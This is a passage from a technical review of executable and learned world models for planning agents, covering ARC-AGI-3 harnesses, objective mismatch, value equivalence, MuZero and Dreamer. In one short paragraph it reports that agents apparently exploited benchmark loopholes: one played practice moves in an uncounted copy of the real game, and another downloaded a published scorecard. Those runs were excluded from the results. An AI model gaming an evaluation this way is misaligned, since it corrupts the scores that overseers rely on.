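1. Act in the real environment and record each observation, action, reward and next observation.
2. Have a language model write or revise a program that predicts these transitions and recognises the goal.
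3. Replay the recorded actions in the program. If a prediction differs from the record, go back to step 2.
4. Search the program for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
5. Carry out the plan one action at a time, comparing each prediction with what really happens.
6. At the first mismatch, drop the rest of the plan, add the new transition to the record and go back to step 2.

The check in step 3 is strict. If $s_i$, $a_i$ and $r_i$ are the recorded states, actions and rewards, Courtis and colleagues accept a transition program $\hat T$ and a reward program $\hat R$ only if

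$$\hat T(s_i,a_i)=s_{i+1}\quad\text{and}\quad \hat R(s_i,a_i,s_{i+1})=r_i$$

for every recorded step $i$.

Suppose an agent enters the two-room grid, knows where the goal is and has already stepped left and back. Its first program includes the edges of the grid but no inner wall, which fits everything it has seen. The search returns "right, right", the agent bumps into the wall, and the prediction fails. A new rule that "right" never works would explain the bump but fail the replay, because "right" worked earlier from the column to the left. A wall in that cell explains both moves. The next plan takes the agent up one row, where it hits the wall again, and the one after that takes it through the door. From its first bump to the goal, the agent makes eight moves, compared with six if it had known the map.

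In what Courtis and colleagues call goal-directed falsification, a plan either reaches the goal or produces evidence against a part of the model that matters for reaching it.

Passing the replay doesn't show that a program can predict what happens in states the agent has never visited. A program that looked up every recorded transition in a table would pass but couldn't predict any new ones. OPINE-World therefore rejects programs that refer to the file of recorded transitions, and Rodionov's agent gets regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.

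### From translating problems to writing models

In early systems, people wrote the world model. In LLM+P (2023), a person supplies the rules that state what each action requires and changes. A language model translates a description of the starting state and the goal into a formal planning problem, which a classical planner solves. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, contrasts this setup with games in which the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal.

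WorldCoder, from 2024, writes a Python model of its environment from its own interactions, revises the program when its predictions contradict a recorded transition, and plans with it. Code World Models, from the same year, uses search to write the program as well as to plan with it. A Monte Carlo tree search over versions of the code selects which one the language model should extend or repair next.

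*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) applies the idea to board and card games. A language model turns the written rules and some recorded play into a program, and a tree search uses the program to choose moves. In nine of ten games, this agent matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that chose its moves directly. Four of the games were new, so they couldn't have been in Gemini's training data. The agent was given the rules, so it had much less to learn than WorldCoder.

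### What does it mean when the search finds nothing?

The planner sends the world-model program only a state and an action, and gets back a predicted state and perhaps a reward. It then returns a plan or reports that it found none. If a plan fails in the real environment, the failure reveals a wrong prediction, which the agent can use to repair the program. If the planner finds no plan, the agent gets no such evidence. The program may lack a rule that the solution needs, or the planner may have stopped before reaching a solution that the program allows.

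How an agent should read this result depends on how good its planner is. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is correct before the search, and $q$ the probability that the planner finds a plan if it is. To keep things simple, suppose that a wrong model never yields a plan. After a failed search, the probability that the model is correct is

$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{p\,(1-q) + (1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and a planner that succeeds half the time on correct models, the model is still 82% likely to be correct after planning fails, so an agent that rewrites it will usually be changing a correct program. With a planner that succeeds 99% of the time on correct models, the probability falls to 8%, and rewriting the model makes sense.

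WorldCoder can mistake a planning failure for an error in its program. It requires the program to fit the record and to allow some plan that reaches a reward, so if the planner can't find such a plan, a correct program appears to be wrong. Courtis and colleagues tested WorldCoder on small grid tasks and gave its planner 24 hours of computing time. In a task where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up an object, the planner never found a plan that reached the reward. They attribute this to the lack of a heuristic written for the task.

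In Sokoban with three boxes, WorldCoder also used up its 24 hours without mastering the task, even with the best planner setting that Courtis and colleagues tried. In the episodes it solved, its solutions averaged only 4% more moves than the shortest possible, which suggests that the program was right and the search ran out of time. OPINE-World, whose language model may rewrite the planner as well as the world model, mastered both tasks. These results establish that the planner failed, but not how often WorldCoder then changed a correct program.

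A planner can reduce the ambiguity by reporting why it stopped. Suppose the agent's program wrongly shows the door on the grid as a wall. Breadth-first search expands the six cells of the left room and runs out of states. Since the task has a solution, the program must have an error, either in the wall or in the goal test. If the search had instead reached its budget with states left to expand, the program might still be correct. TheoryCoder's flat search timed out this way on two levels for which its program was correct. Planners that sample action sequences, such as CEM, always stop because they reach their budget, so they can't prove that the model contains no plan.

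Games with several levels allow another check. Rodionov's agent reruns its planner on every level it has completed and tests whether the resulting plan wins in the program. The agent has a winning sequence on record for each of these levels, so if the program reproduces that win and the planner still finds no winning plan, the search is at fault. This is close to the known-solution test of Jia and colleagues, and the agent can run it during play. It can't show whether the program or the search is at fault on the level where the agent is stuck, but it gives a rough estimate of $q$.

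When OPINE-World finds no plan, it usually treats this as a lack of knowledge and tries actions whose effects are uncertain. This is a good response if the program lacks a rule. But if the search was too short, the agent uses real moves to learn things it didn't need to know.

### ARC-AGI-3

Most recent work on these agents uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of possible actions, but no rules and no stated goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels often add new mechanics. People without special training have solved every game.

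The score, relative human action efficiency, compares the number of actions the agent used on each completed level with the number people needed on their first attempt. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first counts for 1/21 of the total and the last for 6/21, so an agent that clears only the first level at human pace scores 4.76%. To score 100%, an agent must complete every level about as efficiently as people do.

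A separate world model is unusually attractive here because only actions in the real game count, and unnecessary experiments there lower the score. An agent can try a million moves in its own program without losing any points, though a longer search takes more computing time and money.

Anyone can download 25 of the games, which have 183 levels in total. The foundation keeps the others semi-private or fully private, to test whether an agent can handle games that neither its developers nor its language model has seen. It considers the public games easier and treats them as a demonstration set. The next comparisons all use the public games.

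### One agent or several?

Rodionov's first system leaves almost everything to a single agent, OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The agent starts with empty templates for the transition rules, reading and drawing the screen, and the planner, and fills them in as it plays. A small script passes messages between the agent and the game but contains no knowledge of how to play. A helper program carries out plans and stops when the real screen differs from the predicted one. The agent is instructed to use this helper but can also send actions directly to the game.

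An earlier version of the agent also appears to have tried out moves in a second copy of the real game, where they didn't count, instead of in its world model. Another agent appears to have downloaded a published scorecard or related material. Rodionov closed these loopholes and excluded the old runs from the results.

OPINE-World divides the work between an agent that plays and an agent that writes the program. Between them, the system keeps notes in plain language and a count of what each action has done to each type of object. Suppose "right" has moved the player six times and done nothing four times. The games have no randomness, so this mixed record means that the agent's description of the situation is missing a relevant detail. If the system adds whether there is a wall to the right, it finds that the player moved in the six cases without a wall and stayed still in the four with one.

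The system then scores its uncertainty about each group as

$$1 - \frac{s}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $s$ is how often the most common outcome occurred. The undivided record would score 0.45, while the two new groups score 0.14 and 0.20. The playing agent can now spend its moves on something it understands less well.

Courtis and colleagues removed this count and the guidance based on it. With the language model Claude Opus 4.8, the average score fell from 78.4% to 58.2%, and the number of completed games fell from 20 to 12. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the reduced version encountered 449 distinct effects and the full system 920. The reduced version's programs still covered 96.4% of the effects it had encountered. The losses came mostly from missing evidence, which neither better programming nor a longer search could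 have supplied.

*Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun et al., 2026) presents DreamTeam, which has six roles. An Observer turns the screen into a structured state, and a Simulator predicts the next state. One Explorer writes reusable strategies and tests them in the model, and another proposes actions that might reveal something new. A Critic looks for mistakes in the Explorers' proposals, and a Team Leader decides what to do.

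Separating the parts is meant to make errors easier to repair. In one game, the program predicted that an obstacle would block the player, but touching it ended the game. The Observer had not listed the obstacle as an object, and the Simulator had no rule that contact was deadly. The system sent each component its part of the error, then replayed earlier transitions to check that the repairs hadn't broken anything.

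This routing works only when a prediction has turned out wrong. When a strategy fails to reach its goal inside the model, there is no wrong prediction to route. The failed search is therefore still ambiguous, and the Team Leader has to judge whether the model is reliable enough to plan with or whether the team should explore further.

Running six roles also takes a lot of computation and time. Each step took an average of 11.5 language-model calls, about 693,000 input tokens and nearly three and a half minutes. DreamTeam scored 38.4% over two runs, slightly more than the 36.1% that an earlier agent from the company Symbolica scored in a single run. DreamTeam also used fewer actions per game, 444 compared with 643.

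In Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the agent first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how these properties change, tests it against the history of play and uses it to plan.

| System | Language model | Score on the public games |
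|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 | 38.4% |
| Rodionov's single agent | GPT-5.4 | 41.3% |
| Rodionov's single agent | GPT-5.5 | 58.1% |
| OPINE-World | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% |
| OPINE-World | GPT-5.5 | 84.3% |
| Schema | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.4% |
| Schema | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 99.0% |

The table isn't a fair ranking of the designs, because the systems used different language models. Zeng and colleagues also reran Schema on any game where it scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. The other systems got no reruns. The fairest comparison is between the two systems that used only GPT-5.5. Courtis and colleagues list Rodionov's agent at 63.7% with that model, about 20 points below OPINE-World, so the design around a language model can make a large difference. The number of roles seems to matter less, since the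 single agent did better than the team of six.

### Does the agent need an executable model?

These systems combine so many ideas that their scores can't show which ones helped. In July 2026, Rodionov therefore compared four versions of a simplified agent, each of which adds one requirement to the version before it:

- The text version keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The executable version also keeps a world model and a planner as programs, in any form it likes.
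- The simplification version gets additional prompts to simplify these programs between levels and after failed attempts.
- The verification version has to use a fixed program structure and reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and it gets tools that check the model and the planner.

All four versions are coding agents with access to Python. The text version can write a short script at any point, but it doesn't have to maintain a simulator. Rodionov ran each version once on all 25 public games, with two language models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average scores in percent.

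| | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 34.16 | 40.67 | 58.85 | 72.51 |
| Executable | 33.54 | 44.72 | 51.16 | 69.70 |
| Simplification | 30.60 | 53.10 | 58.35 | 73.09 |
| Verification | 39.16 | 53.72 | 65.64 | 74.78 |

Requiring an executable model helped in only one of the four settings. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, it lowered the score by almost eight points. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game. The prompts to simplify helped in every setting except the weakest, where the agent may not yet have had a stable model to simplify.

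The verification version came first every time. If all four versions were equally good, a given one would do that in only about one in 256 such studies, so the advantage is probably real. Its size is uncertain, because the lead over the next-best version ranged from 0.6 to 6.8 points, and luck in a single game can shift the average by more than the smaller leads. For example, with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification version got stuck in one game and scored 4.76%, while the simplification version scored 100%. A perfect score in that game would have raised the verification version's average by 3.8 points.

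The study also can't show that the replay check alone produced the advantage, because the verification version had a fixed program structure and ready-made tools as well. Weighted by price, the verification version's token use was 1.8 to 3.3 times that of the text version. With GPT-5.5, the text version at extra high effort scored seven points more than the verification version at high effort, at a third of the cost.

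Rodionov then updated the text and verification versions and ran both with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Score | Levels completed | Actions | Cost (millions of weighted tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, extra high effort | 92.34% | 178 of 183 | | 32 |
| Verification, extra high effort | 98.97% | 183 of 183 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Text, maximum effort | 95.97% | 183 of 183 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Verification, maximum effort | 98.77% | 183 of 183 | 7,758 | 103 |

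At maximum effort, the agent with plain text notes completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. A strong model therefore didn't need a permanent executable world model to finish these games, although verification still reduced the number of actions it took. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after the games became public, so they may have been in its training data. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and games from the agent, but the model could still have recognised a game from its screen.

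The four versions differ in how they store and check the model, and every agent could choose its own search method. The study didn't vary the search budget or sort the failures by cause, so it can't show on how many of the unsolved levels the agent had a correct model but its search failed.

### False models and unused ones

Evidence from weaker agents suggests that the world model is often the main problem. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games and the reasoning behind each move. In the most common failure, the agent noticed what an action did but didn't turn this into a correct general rule. In others, it mistook the game for a familiar one such as Tetris or Breakout, or it completed a level without understanding why.

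In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real mechanic, and the agent never recovered. More search would not have helped, because it was planning with the wrong rules. Replaying the first level might have exposed the mistake if the record contained a move that contradicted the theory.

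Another example is less clear. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one action rotated a bucket, and by its sixth that another poured the paint. It never inferred that it should turn the bucket and then pour to copy the target picture. ARC Prize counts this as a false world model, but it looks at least as much like a failure to plan or to recognise the goal, because the agent had identified what both actions did.

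The two models in this analysis scored below 1% on the semi-private games, and they played without the programs, replay checks and planners described above. The analysis is good evidence of how a language model fails on its own in an unfamiliar game, but weaker evidence about an agent whose program already reproduces everything the agent has seen.

An agent gains little from a good world model if it doesn't consult it properly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents that could call a separate world model to preview the results of their actions. Some agents rarely called it, others misused its predictions, and access to the model sometimes made performance worse. The agents mainly struggled to decide when to simulate and what to conclude from the result. This kind of failure would look like a search failure, because the agent never examined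 a plan that its model could have shown to be good, but a larger search budget wouldn't fix it.

### Scores on games the agents have not seen

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* treats scores on the public games as self-reported and generally doesn't verify them. The best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol came out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in the official test, but 92% with Rodionov's text version. Most of that difference must come from the *harness*, the software that passes observations to a language model and manages its memory and tools.

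Some of the improvement in agents' scores came from memory alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with two settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations instead of losing them. Neither setting adds a world model or a planner.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows the same effect on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, GPT-6 Astra scored from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. In a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves, it scored at least 98.4% at all of these effort levels, with a best result of 99.9%, and cost less to run.

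Later models have done about as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't name the harness, but GPT-6's entry of 99.95% fits its result in the harness that preserves reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also used such a harness for its perfect score.

Smaller models still depend more on the system around them. In the foundation's 2026 contest, the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open-source model on a single graphics card. The entry's agents test hypotheses with short series of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files. This design is closer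 to Rodionov's text version than to the version with a fixed simulator and exact replay.

The strongest models also seem to do much of the modelling without being told to. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, which was given no separate simulator or planner, described unfamiliar games as compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

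## When is it better to train the model and the planner together?

GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3 without a separate simulator or planner, which fits an older argument against separating the two. Training a model only to predict does not favour the details that matter for decisions. If the model is trained together with the planner, it can leave out details that don't affect decisions, and a trained policy can replace much of the search.

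### Accurate about the wrong things

Suppose a model predicts video frames of 10,000 pixels, in which a ball covers four. Putting the ball in the wrong place makes eight pixels wrong, and if each is off by 1, the squared error is 8. Being off by only 0.1 on every background pixel gives an error of about 100. A model with limited capacity therefore reduces its error more by predicting the background accurately, even if only the ball affects the score. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses background pixels to illustrate *objective mismatch*, the gap between what a model is trained to optimize and what a planner needs.

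The term comes from Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In the usual method, training and planning solve two separate problems:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a_{t:t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i).$$

The first fits the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded next states $s'_i$ as likely as possible. The reward $r$ appears only in the second.

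Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal, then ran a CEM planner with each one. The planner tended to earn more reward with models that assigned a higher likelihood to data from expert runs, but likelihood on data from the whole state space had no clear relationship to reward.

They then took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the agent do badly without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Because they searched for these parameters on purpose, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a model. But it does show that a model can have a good prediction score and still make the agent do badly.

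A simple remedy is to give more weight to transitions near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires already having a good path. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the real return. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from predicted ones. The model learns to make its predictions look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where they don't. An algorithm loosely based on this bound was competitive with earlier methods and did better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

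### When a wrong model is good enough

How much can a model leave out without harming the planner? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact answer for planners that work with values. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, one step of planning computes

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s')\big],$$

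where the expectation is over the policy's action and the model's next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result in every state, for every policy and function in those sets.

The two-room grid could have a screen on the wall that keeps changing colour. One model predicts both the agent's cell and the next colour. Another predicts the cell correctly but always predicts a black screen, so its prediction of the full state is nearly always wrong. The reward depends only on the cell, so each plan has the same value under both models, and both rank the plans in the same order.

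Equivalence can also be much narrower. Suppose a third model is correct except that it predicts that "up" from the start leads to the top-left corner instead of the cell directly above. Both cells are five moves from the goal and have a value of about 0.66, so a planner that looks one step ahead with this value function still chooses correctly. A planner that rolls out whole plans goes wrong, because in this model the winning sequence "up, up, right, right, down, down" ends at the door instead of the goal. If the goal moved to the cell directly above the start, even the one-step planner would go wrong. The model predicts that "up" ends two moves from this cell, so the planner would prefer to push against the wall and stay one move away.

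Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions to the sets leaves fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains. A table of transition probabilities for the grid's 13 cells and four actions has 676 entries. If the model must be right for all four actions and for $k$ independent value functions, their bound leaves at most $676 - 52k$ degrees of freedom, so 13 such functions determine the transitions completely. An agent that must be ready for any goal needs the true model, so it gains nothing from value equivalence.

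Training the model and the planner together helps most when the model is small and has a narrow purpose. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of models for several small tasks, including cart-pole, and trained them either for likelihood or for value equivalence. Planning with the value-equivalent models earned more reward, especially when capacity was low.

### MuZero: search as a teacher

MuZero applies this idea on a large scale. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it at DeepMind as a successor to AlphaZero, which needed the rules of each game. MuZero has three networks. One encodes observations as a hidden state, one predicts the next hidden state and the reward for an action, and one gives a policy and a value for a hidden state. Training repeats the following loop:

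1. The agent encodes what it sees and starts a tree search from that hidden state.
2. At each state $z$ in the tree, the search follows the action $a$ with the highest value of
$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)},$$
where $Q$ is the average return found so far, $N$ counts earlier visits and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. The policy $\pi$ thus steers the search towards promising actions.
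3. When the search reaches a new state, the value network estimates the rest of the game, so no random play is needed.
4. The agent picks a real action in proportion to how often the search tried it, and stores the result.
5. Training takes a stored stretch of play and runs the model along the actions the agent really took, for five steps. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted policy with the search's visit counts, and the predicted value with later rewards plus the search's own estimate.
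6. All three networks change together to reduce these errors, and the next search uses the improved versions.

Suppose the policy initially rates two moves equally, and a search of 50 simulations tries the first 40 times and the second 10 times. Training then moves the policy towards 80% and 20%. The next search starts from the updated policy and can use its simulations to make finer distinctions. Training the policy on the search's choices should also reduce the mismatch that Chang and colleagues blamed for overestimated values.

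The loss does not compare hidden states with the agent's later observations, so the model can drop the colour of the screen or represent the game in a way that no person would recognise.

With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On Atari it used 50 simulations and beat the best earlier agent, which had no model, in 42 of 57 games. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, yet it played as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with a perfect one when both had up to ten seconds. On Atari, results stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and the policy played well without search.

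### What did the search contribute?

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested what search contributes to MuZero by using it for some purposes and not others. The eight tasks included Sokoban, Go on a small board, Atari games and controlling simulated bodies. The paper reports performance on a scale where 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full MuZero.

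| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing moves after training | 100% |

Search provided most of its benefit during learning, when it gave the policy better targets and led the agent to more useful experience. After training, search was crucial on only a few tasks, notably Go and Acrobot, where the goal is to swing a two-part pendulum upright.

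Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training still learned reasonably good policies, even for Go and Sokoban. More simulations in training helped at first, but too many hurt performance in many environments. After training, raising the number of simulations to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points. When the real simulator replaced the learned model, the same increase improved the score by only about two points.

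Switching the planner to breadth-first search made performance collapse, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, this search needs only five expansions to compare all five possible moves by their estimated values, yet choosing moves this way worked much worse than following the policy without search. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that the value network is unreliable for moves that the policy rarely makes. This weakness doesn't show up with MuZero's own search because that search seldom tries such moves.

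These results are from 2020 and cover agents that were each trained on one task, in mostly predictable environments. Hamrick and colleagues caution that popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, may not require much sophisticated reasoning.

### Plans the model has not seen

A jointly trained model learns from the behaviour of its own agent, so it may be inaccurate for other behaviour. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this on cart-pole, a lunar landing task and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that MuZero's model predicted for short action sequences with the real rewards. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. On the first two tasks, models from early in training were also very inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits how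 far planning can improve a policy, because errors in the model may keep planning from identifying a better one.

He and colleagues then gave all actions equal weight in the search instead of following the policy, and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model. This worked to some extent on cart-pole, though much less well than with the true dynamics, and failed completely on the landing task and Breakout. When the policy guided the search again, the search beat the policy alone on cart-pole and the landing task but never on Breakout.

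The policy therefore also keeps the search where the model is accurate. Jia and colleagues' warm start had a similar effect by keeping CEM near demonstrations. A strong policy also guided MuZero's search in Go, which may explain how it could search for ten seconds without being misled. The three test tasks are small, and He and colleagues expect that models with additional prediction losses might be more accurate on unfamiliar plans.

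They also speculate that MuZero's model may matter less as a simulator than as extra structure that helps the networks represent good policies and values. Work on Sokoban makes this plausible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play the game by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a world model or search procedure. The network solved more levels when given extra computing steps before its first move, as a planner would. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found plans inside a network of this kind. They could read from its internal activity which way it would push boxes across particular squares, and altering that activity changed its moves. Evidently a network can learn both to predict and to search without anyone building in a component for either, at least for one game with fixed rules.

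### Dreamer: practising inside the model

The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, instead learn a world model by predicting observations, then use it to train a policy by trial and error. This is background planning, as in Dyna, so the agent doesn't search when it acts.

The third version was the first agent to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations or a planned series of lessons. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) also tests which training signals the agent depends on, by stopping one of two sources from shaping the model's internal states: rewards and values, or image reconstruction. Rewards in Minecraft are rare, while every frame gives the model something to predict. The agent relied mainly on reconstruction, which is evidence against a strict reading of value equivalence.

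Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, present the fourth version, which never plays the real game while it learns. Its data are 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Training has three phases:

1. A world model learns to predict the video from past frames and actions.
2. The network gains outputs for the policy and the reward. The policy learns to imitate the recorded players, while the model keeps learning to predict.
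3. The world model is frozen. The policy practises in imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations, and a value network estimates the rewards beyond the end of each one. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation it started from.

The agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of hour-long episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained only by imitation made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the world model improved on imitation most at the harder stages. However, a fixed series of prompts guided the agent through the intermediate tasks.

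An experienced Minecraft player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond. The game requires 20 actions a second. The world model generates 21 frames a second on one graphics processor, so the 45,000 model calls used for a single Push-T decision would take about 36 minutes if the planner made them one after another. Searching at every step would be far too slow in Minecraft, while a policy needs only one pass through the network.

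Dreamer 4 is only partly an example of joint training. The model learns mostly from prediction, and its design stops the task description from influencing the predicted frames. Hafner and colleagues also tried training the whole network in the third phase, but this used more compute and brought only small additional benefits.

### The two lines move closer together

Meanwhile, the MuZero family has added more prediction targets. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes ScaleZero, which keeps MuZero's targets for reward, policy and value but also learns to predict the next latent state. On 26 Atari games, 18 control tasks and four text games, ScaleZero performed about as well as single-task agents.

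When ScaleZero's predecessor, UniZero, trained a single network on eight Atari games together, it played Pong well, but its scores in harder games such as Seaquest rose and then collapsed. Pu and colleagues found that many of the network's units had stopped responding, and they attribute the problem to conflict between the games' training signals. ScaleZero reduces this conflict by sending different inputs through different parts of the network.

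Search still seems to help when experience is scarce. In the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent gets about two hours of play per game. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists EfficientZero V2, a MuZero descendant that searches at every step, as the best agent on this benchmark. The paper compares its own agent only with others that don't search. In *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), a single model for all the benchmark's games reached 110.4% of the human score.

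Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces Dreamer-CDP, a version of Dreamer that learns without reconstructing images, and notes that earlier attempts at this had consistently performed worse on hard benchmarks.

*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) merges the model and planner further, into a single network that proposes an action, generates an image of the likely result and reasons about it before acting. Reinforcement learning, with rewards only for completing the task, teaches the network to allocate its own search by choosing when to generate more possible futures and which alternatives to try.

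### What a separate model makes possible

A predictive model can be used for goals that nobody had in mind when it was trained. Singh could replace the planning cost on Two-Room without retraining the world model. MuZero's model predicts the rewards of the game it learned, and its hidden state may have dropped information that a new task needs. If the agent on the grid now has to press a button when the screen turns red, the model that always predicts black is useless. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly argues that fitting a model closely to the agent's current behaviour is often acceptable for a single task but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes.

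A world model trained to predict can also learn from data that have no rewards and few recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on 2,541 hours of video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 of those hours. On one measure of image accuracy, it achieved 85% of the gain from having all the actions, and on another, the whole gain. MuZero's training can't use such video, because its targets come from rewards and its own searches.

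A separate model is also easier to test. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 Minecraft tasks, such as building a wall, inside the world model instead of the game. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and five in the best earlier model they tested. The test involves no policy or planner, so any failure is due to the model. With MuZero, nobody can look at a predicted hidden state and see what is wrong with it. Training MuZero to reconstruct its observations as well may offer a compromise. When Hamrick and colleagues did this, the model became slightly more accurate and the agent's behaviour stayed much the same.

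If the parts are distinct, one can keep working when another fails. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained Dreamer-type agents on one task after another while keeping all their old experience. The policy lost its earlier skills, but the world model still predicted the old tasks' rewards and endings about as well as before.

Nijjer then froze the model and tried to restore a lost skill without any new experience. Reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts failed in all three runs, but training the policy to imitate the best imagined rollouts succeeded in all three. Three runs are few, but the comparison is a clear example of an accurate model that led to good behaviour with one learning method and not with another.

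### Choosing a design

Whether to train the model and the planner together depends mostly on how often the goal changes. Joint training suits a single game with a fixed score, because the model can leave out details that don't affect the score, and the agent will mostly face situations like those it trained on. A household robot that gets a new goal image every few minutes needs a model that predicts more than any single task requires, and a planning objective that its users can replace.

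The choice between searching at each decision and training a policy in advance depends on how much compute a model call takes and how many decisions the agent will make. Suppose training a policy takes a billion model calls and a search takes 45,000 per decision. The policy uses fewer calls in total after about 22,000 decisions. An agent that acts 20 times a second reaches that number in under 20 minutes, while a robot that makes ten decisions per task would have to use the same policy for more than 2,000 tasks. If the model is a short program that runs millions of steps a second, as some executable world models are, search may be practical even for frequent decisions.

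The time available for each decision can matter more than total compute when choosing between a policy and search. A Go player has seconds or minutes per move and can use both together, which gave MuZero its best results. A robot that has to catch itself when it slips must rely on a policy, even if search would take little compute on average.

Many agents face a mixture of these conditions, and Dreamer 4's order of training suits them well. The agent first learns a general model from prediction, then trains a policy and value function for each common task. It can add a short search guided by that policy when a decision allows time. For an unfamiliar goal, the agent can still use the model, but it needs a new cost function for planning and probably a wider search, since its old policy may favor the wrong actions.
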